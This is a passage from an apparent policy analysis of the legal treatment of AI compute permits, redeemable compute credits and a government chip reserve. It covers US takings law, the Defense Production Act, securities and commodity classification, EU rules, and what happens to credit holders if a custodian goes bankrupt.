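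If emergencies took up ninety days in ten years, interruptible compute would be unavailable about 2.5 percent of the time. Its discount would have to be larger than 2.5 percent, because the interruptions would probably come when compute was scarce and an hour was worth most. Researchers whose jobs can stop and restart would be the natural buyers.

The strict procedure would protect the number of credits and the conversion method, and a faster one would govern the emergency call. An official outside the agency that wants the machines could approve the call within hours, for at most 90 days, and the compensation fund would pay from the first day. The call would end automatically unless the legislature extended it. This would avoid the Bank of England's position after 1815, when each postponement of the return to gold payments needed only another request.

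## How would the law treat the credits and the reserve?

No US or EU law appears to create tradable compute permits or redeemable compute credits, so a court would have to reason from older cases about pollution allowances, farm quotas, gold bonds and stored goods. Based on those cases, a government could probably cancel a permit without paying for it, but it would owe money if it broke its promise to honour a redeemable credit.

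### Is a permit property?

Congress settled this question for sulphur dioxide allowances in 1990. The U.S. Code defines an allowance as an "authorization" to emit one ton, and 42 U.S.C. 7651b(f) adds that an allowance "does not constitute a property right" and that the United States may limit or end it. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation only when the government takes private property. So if Congress cancelled half the allowances, their holders would almost certainly have no constitutional claim, even if they had paid the full market price the day before.

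A compute permit would need a similar clause if it lasted for years or holders could bank it. Without one, cancelling five of the ten permits in the two-firm example, already sold at $40 million each, could lead to claims for $200 million. If permits expired each year, the government could issue fewer the next year.

The government might win even without the clause. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled on peanut quotas, which farmers could sell or lease until Congress abolished them in 2002. The court agreed that the quotas were property but found no taking that required compensation, because Congress had created them and never promised to keep them.

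But the clause doesn't specify who may exercise the government's power. A 2005 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule would have made many power stations surrender two or more sulphur allowances, instead of one, for each ton they emitted. In *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), a federal appeals court held that Congress had not given the agency power to limit the allowances. A compute regulator that wanted to adjust risk weights or reduce what existing permits allow would need a statute that explicitly grants that power.

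Between private parties, a permit has to work more like property, or nobody would buy it or lend against it. In the English case *Armstrong v Winnington* (2012), a fraudster had tricked a company out of 21,000 EU carbon allowances and sold them. The High Court treated the allowances as property, and the victim won its claim against a buyer that had ignored warning signs. The EU's carbon market law largely leaves national courts to decide whether allowances are property. A compute law could settle the question for permits by making them property in disputes with thieves, lenders and other creditors, but not in disputes with the government.

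### Could an agency impose a cap?

An American agency would struggle to find authority for a compute cap in existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to cap power-plant emissions at a level that would push the industry away from coal. It held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Export-control law is clearer, but it covers technology that goes abroad or to foreigners, not an American developer's domestic training run.

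The nearest existing power is in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption and hardship in that market. These conditions suit a government that can't get enough chips, not one that thinks developers are using too many. The revoked US order on AI used the Act only to make developers report large training runs.

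A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control of the civilian market to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. That might be long enough for an emergency freeze, but a permit market needs rules that last longer.

Even without new legislation, compute can play a smaller part in law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court could treat a model's training compute as evidence that its developer should have foreseen a harm. Agencies could also consider training compute when they weigh the effects of a new rule.

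Congress could probably create a cap on compute under its power over interstate commerce. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), an Ohio farmer had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat but sowed 23. He argued that the government couldn't penalise him for wheat he used on his own farm. The Supreme Court disagreed, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A developer that trains models on its own chips and sells no computing time would be in much the same position. Congress should expressly authorise any auction of permits, since a court might regard the sale as a tax that an agency can't impose by itself.

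The EU would need new legislation too. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't limit how many such models they may train. A permit market might be easier to pass than a tax, because EU tax measures generally need the consent of every member state. That requirement helped defeat a carbon tax in the 1990s. The EU's carbon market needed only a qualified majority.

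### Buying chips under the Defense Production Act

A government can buy chips with money appropriated by its legislature. In its 2027 budget, the Trump administration requests $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than 150 times the cost of the chips in the hypothetical reserve. In November 2026 Congress and the administration were still arguing over how to fund the defence budget.

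Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a Vanderbilt University white paper, argues that a president could start without a special appropriation. He relies on two parts of the Act:

- Title III lets the president buy an industrial resource or critical technology needed for national defence, for government use or resale. Since 2003 the Act's definition of national defence has included protecting critical infrastructure, which can be "cyber-based". Dodge thinks GPUs qualify.
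- Title I lets the president put the government's order ahead of a supplier's other customers. The Biden administration used it during the baby formula shortage of 2022.

The president could order an agency to build the cloud, perhaps by expanding NAIRR, and the money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund. The government would be the cloud's main user at first. Dodge hopes it will later serve researchers and the public and weaken the largest cloud companies' hold on the market.

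Before a Title III purchase, the president must find that the item is essential to national defence, that industry would not otherwise supply enough of it, and that buying it is the most practical and cost-effective solution. Purchases above $50 million also need an act of Congress. At $30,000 per H100, $50 million buys about 1,670 chips, and the hypothetical reserve would cost six times that limit. But the president can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or to prevent a shortage that would severely harm national defence, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

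The Fund is also small. It can carry over at most $750 million from year to year, enough to buy 25,000 H100s but not the buildings, power and staff to run them. Congress can add more at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since 2020, and the Pentagon requested another $30.4 billion for 2027.

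Dodge's argument is plausible but has a gap. Title III purchases are supposed to create or protect domestic industrial capability, but most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. Dodge could reply that the cloud itself would be the domestic capability. His claim that AI would also advance the Act's support for renewable energy is weaker, because he concedes that large AI systems use a lot of electricity.

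Presidents have read the Act broadly. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the Act's funding to increase oil refining and lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

A more practical problem is that the Act keeps expiring. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that it lapsed in October and November 2025. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). According to the Congressional Record (2026), a stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December, so most of the Act's powers will end then unless Congress renews them again. This year's defence bill could extend them again, but in mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future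 as uncertain.

The House bill mentioned above, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Its effect on a compute reserve would be mixed:

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases above the threshold | Act of Congress above $50 million, unless waived | Notice to Congress above $100 million |
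| Money the Fund can carry over | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Priority orders | When the president considers them necessary for national defence | Only in a declared emergency or natural disaster |

The bill would therefore make it easier to buy chips but harder to get them ahead of other buyers. In any case, a reserve that replaces its hardware every five years needs its own law, because the Act could lapse when a large order is due.

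### When must the government pay?

The original Defense Production Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A president can't exercise it without authorization from Congress. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

If Congress did authorise a seizure, the owners would be entitled to compensation. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme that supported raisin prices by requiring growers to set aside part of their crop for a government reserve, 47 percent in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though growers kept a right to any profit left over from selling the reserve. By the same logic, Congress couldn't fill a compute reserve by making each cloud company hand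 over a tenth of its chips for nothing. A cap is different because the owner keeps the chips and can still sell them or use them within the limit. Courts usually allow such regulation without compensation unless the economic damage is extreme.

Compensation normally equals market value, which for a temporary seizure means rent, but it can also include lost business. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim for the lost value of its delivery routes and customers. A cloud company whose clients left during an emergency could make a similar argument.

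However, in a 1949 case about a requisitioned tugboat, the Court refused to count the part of a price rise that came from the government's own demand when setting compensation. If an emergency doubled GPU rents because agencies were buying up capacity, owners might receive only the earlier rent. The reserve's proposed compensation fund would pay twice the normal rent, and would therefore exceed the constitutional minimum.

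If the government seizes a data centre, the centre's customers may receive no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and a customer lost a contract to buy steel below the market price. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The Defense Production Act also protects a supplier from damages if it breaks a contract to comply with a government order. A laboratory with credits from a private cloud company could therefore lose its computing hours and have no claim against the government or the company.

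A credit holder would be in a better position if the government itself had issued the credits. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects contracts with the government as property. But the right can be worth little if the holder can't prove a loss. In 1933 Congress cancelled the promise in its own bonds to pay in gold. A bondholder named Perry demanded $16,931.25 for his $10,000 bond, its gold value in the devalued dollars. The Court agreed that Congress had no right to break the promise but awarded him nothing extra, because he had not shown that he was worse off.

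A redeemable credit should therefore state what the government owes for each undelivered hour. It should also be backed by money already set aside, because US agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't approved. An open-ended promise to settle in cash, which cost the issuer $170 million in the January example, would probably be unlawful without special legislation. A holder that sued and won in the federal claims court would normally receive money rather than machines.

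The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property, letting a government take possessions only in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and with fair compensation "in good time". The EU's 2023 Chips Act lets the European Commission require certain chip factories in Europe to put critical orders first during a supply crisis, but that power would be of little use for accelerators made in Taiwan.

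### What is a redeemable credit?

A credit's legal category depends on what the issuer promises and how it sells the credit. One credit can fall into more than one category.

| Category | When a credit would fit | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse receipt | The holder can collect a chip | The holder has a claim to the chip itself |
| Prepaid service contract | The issuer owes computing time | The holder is usually an ordinary creditor |
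| Commodity contract | Traders buy hours for later delivery or cash | Fraud and manipulation rules apply, and perhaps derivatives rules |
| Security | Buyers expect profits from the issuer's work | The issuer must register the sale or find an exemption |
| Money | People use it to pay others, or the issuer promises a fixed value | The issuer may need a licence and safe reserves |

Under American commercial law, a warehouse receipt covers goods, meaning movable things. A chip-dollar redeemable for a chip might qualify, but an hour of computing is a service. The distinction matters when an issuer sells more than it can deliver. Holders of receipts for a common stock of grain own the grain together and divide what there is, whereas holders of oversold computing hours have only a claim against the issuer for breach of contract.

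A dated credit is therefore most naturally treated as a prepaid service contract, but the computing hours it covers can also be a commodity. The US definition of a commodity includes services and rights that are the subject of futures trading, so compute would qualify once true futures on it exist. A January sale of August hours could still be exempt from the rules for derivatives if both sides intended delivery. In 2012, US regulators said this exemption can cover an intangible commodity if a seller can transfer ownership and a buyer can consume it. An hour of computing seems to meet both conditions. A credit that the issuer normally settled in cash would be much closer to a derivative.

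A credit that can be spent only on the issuer's own machines is unlikely to count as money. The issuer of Gelfond's dauer, which people could also spend in shops, might need a money-transmission licence. A dollar-denominated token could come under the US stablecoin law of 2025, which takes effect no later than January 2027. That law requires reserves of cash, short-term government debt and similar assets, and bars issuers from paying interest to holders. A chip-dollar backed by hardware and paying a dividend would probably break both rules.

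### Would a compute credit be a security?

American courts use a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946) to decide whether an arrangement is an investment contract, a type of security. The test asks whether people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people who lived far away and had no farming experience. An affiliated company offered to tend the trees, sell the fruit and share the profits. The Supreme Court held that these sales were investment contracts.

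Suppose a private trust owns the hypothetical reserve's 10,000 accelerators. It sells 6.57 million August credits to laboratories at $2.35 each, raising about $15.4 million. Holders can use the credits in August or sell them to other approved users. The trust promises no income and no buy-back.

The laboratories have paid money, so the design meets the first part of the test. It is doubtful that it meets the second, because although all the holders depend on the same machines, each is owed a fixed number of hours, not a share of the trust's profits. The third part helps the trust, because most buyers want to use the computing time. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), the Supreme Court held that shares in a housing cooperative were not securities because people bought them to get somewhere to live.

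If August rents rose to $3.20, a laboratory with 10,000 credits could also sell them at a profit of $8,500. But that profit would come from a rise in market prices, not from the trust's work. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 1980 to find that a sale of silver bars was not an investment contract, so the August credit would probably not be a security.

The answer could change if the trust sold credits to the public as an investment and promised to manage their value. The dauer's bonus payments and buy-backs would make a holder's return depend much more on the issuer's decisions. The chip-dollar's dividend would carry even more legal risk. In *SEC v. Edwards* (2004), investors bought payphones for about $7,000 each and leased them back for a fixed $82 a month to a company that ran them. The Supreme Court held that a fixed return could still count as profit. A company that sold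 chips to the public and rented them back on similar terms would have difficulty showing that its case was different.

Securities law would exempt the federal government or a US state from registering credits that it issued itself. A private trust acting for the government could not assume that it had the same exemption.

### A fund that holds chips

Investors might prefer to buy shares in a fund that owns the hardware. Herman (2026), in *Mutual Funds and Commodity Pools for GPU-Backed Assets*, concludes that a fund holding mainly physical GPUs could not be a US mutual fund, because it would not be an investment company under the Investment Company Act of 1940. That law covers funds that invest mainly in securities. A mutual fund could instead hold shares in compute companies, notes that pay out rental income, or GPU tokens that count as securities under *Howey*. A separate kind of fund,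 a commodity pool, could hold compute futures.

A fund that falls outside the Investment Company Act of 1940 is still subject to other securities laws. For example, the largest American gold trust isn't an investment company under the Act, but it has to register the shares it sells. Investors in a similar GPU trust wouldn't have the protection of the Act's rules on custody and valuation, so the trust's own terms would have to replace them.

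Herman adds that the chips are also subject to export controls. He proposes identity checks that cover how customers will use the computing power, and joint oversight by the securities and commodities regulators. The operator should check whoever redeems a tradable credit as well as its first buyer, because a credit sold to an approved university could end up with a banned user abroad.

### Why are EU carbon allowances financial instruments?

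Since January 2018 the EU has treated carbon allowances as financial instruments, whereas US law treats sulphur allowances as commodities. Before then, EU financial law covered derivatives on carbon allowances but not most sales for immediate delivery. Between 2009 and 2011, criminals used the carbon market for tax fraud and stole allowances from registry accounts, which strengthened the case for closer supervision.

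The classification brings the allowances under EU rules against insider dealing and market manipulation. For instance, a large power company that plans to close a coal plant can't sell its spare allowances until it has told the market about the plan. Firms that trade for clients generally need a licence, but companies that buy allowances for their own emissions can usually do without one. The classification doesn't make an allowance a share or a debt, or settle whether it is property.

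Compute permits would not automatically be financial instruments, because the only permits on the EU's list of such instruments are those that firms can use in its carbon market. Legislators would have to add compute permits, and they have good reason to. A developer that had secretly found a much better way to train models would know before others did that its demand for permits was about to rise, and could buy them cheaply at the sellers' expense before announcing the discovery. Announcing it earlier would protect sellers but might reveal trade secrets, so the law would have to specify how much the developer must disclose.

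Redeemable credits could come under the EU's law on crypto-assets if the issuer recorded them on a blockchain. That law defines a "utility token" as one that gives access only to its issuer's goods or services. An issuer whose machines are already running can offer such tokens without the usual disclosure document, but it loses this exemption if it plans to have them traded on an exchange.

### Whose claims come first if the custodian fails?

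Suppose a private custodian owns the 10,000 chips, sells credits against them and goes bankrupt after a year. The chips would then sell for about $192 million. If a bank has a $150 million loan secured on them, the bank is repaid first, leaving $42 million. Legal and administrative costs take another $12 million.

Credit holders still have claims to 39.42 million hours, worth about $93 million at $2.35 an hour, and suppliers and other creditors claim $57 million. All of them share the remaining $30 million and recover 20 cents on the dollar. In the United States, people who prepaid for personal use would get priority for the first few thousand dollars, but a laboratory would not.

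If a separate trust instead owned the chips and the custodian only ran them, the custodian's bank would have no claim on them. Segregated title means that the law and the records keep the reserve's hardware separate from the custodian's property. A label on the rack is useful evidence, but the contract is more important.

The bankruptcy of the crypto lender Celsius shows how much the wording of account terms can matter. In January 2023 a US judge ruled that about $4.2 billion of digital assets in some 600,000 interest-bearing accounts belonged to the company, because the terms of use gave it ownership. The holders of those accounts became ordinary creditors. Customers with custody accounts, whose terms left ownership with the customer, were in a stronger position.

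Segregated title alone wouldn't keep the machines running if the custodian went bankrupt. In an American bankruptcy, an automatic stay bars even owners from removing their property from the bankrupt company's possession without the court's permission. The custodian may also hold the building lease and the contracts for power and networking. If the chips stood idle for 60 days, the reserve would lose about 13 million accelerator-hours, a third of what it still owed in the example. The trust should therefore hold the lease and contracts itself or have the right to transfer them to another operator immediately.

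Grain can spoil while creditors argue over who owns it, so US bankruptcy law has a faster procedure for dividing it up when a storage company fails. Unused computing hours are lost sooner than grain spoils, so a law creating a compute reserve could include a similar procedure. The law could also let a new operator take over before the court has settled every claim.

The EU leaves most insolvency rules to its member states, but its crypto-asset law requires licensed custodians to keep customers' tokens separate from their own assets. That would protect a laboratory's credits if the company holding its digital wallet failed. The rule wouldn't cover the chips behind those credits, so the reserve would still need a trust to own them in case the company running the data centre failed.
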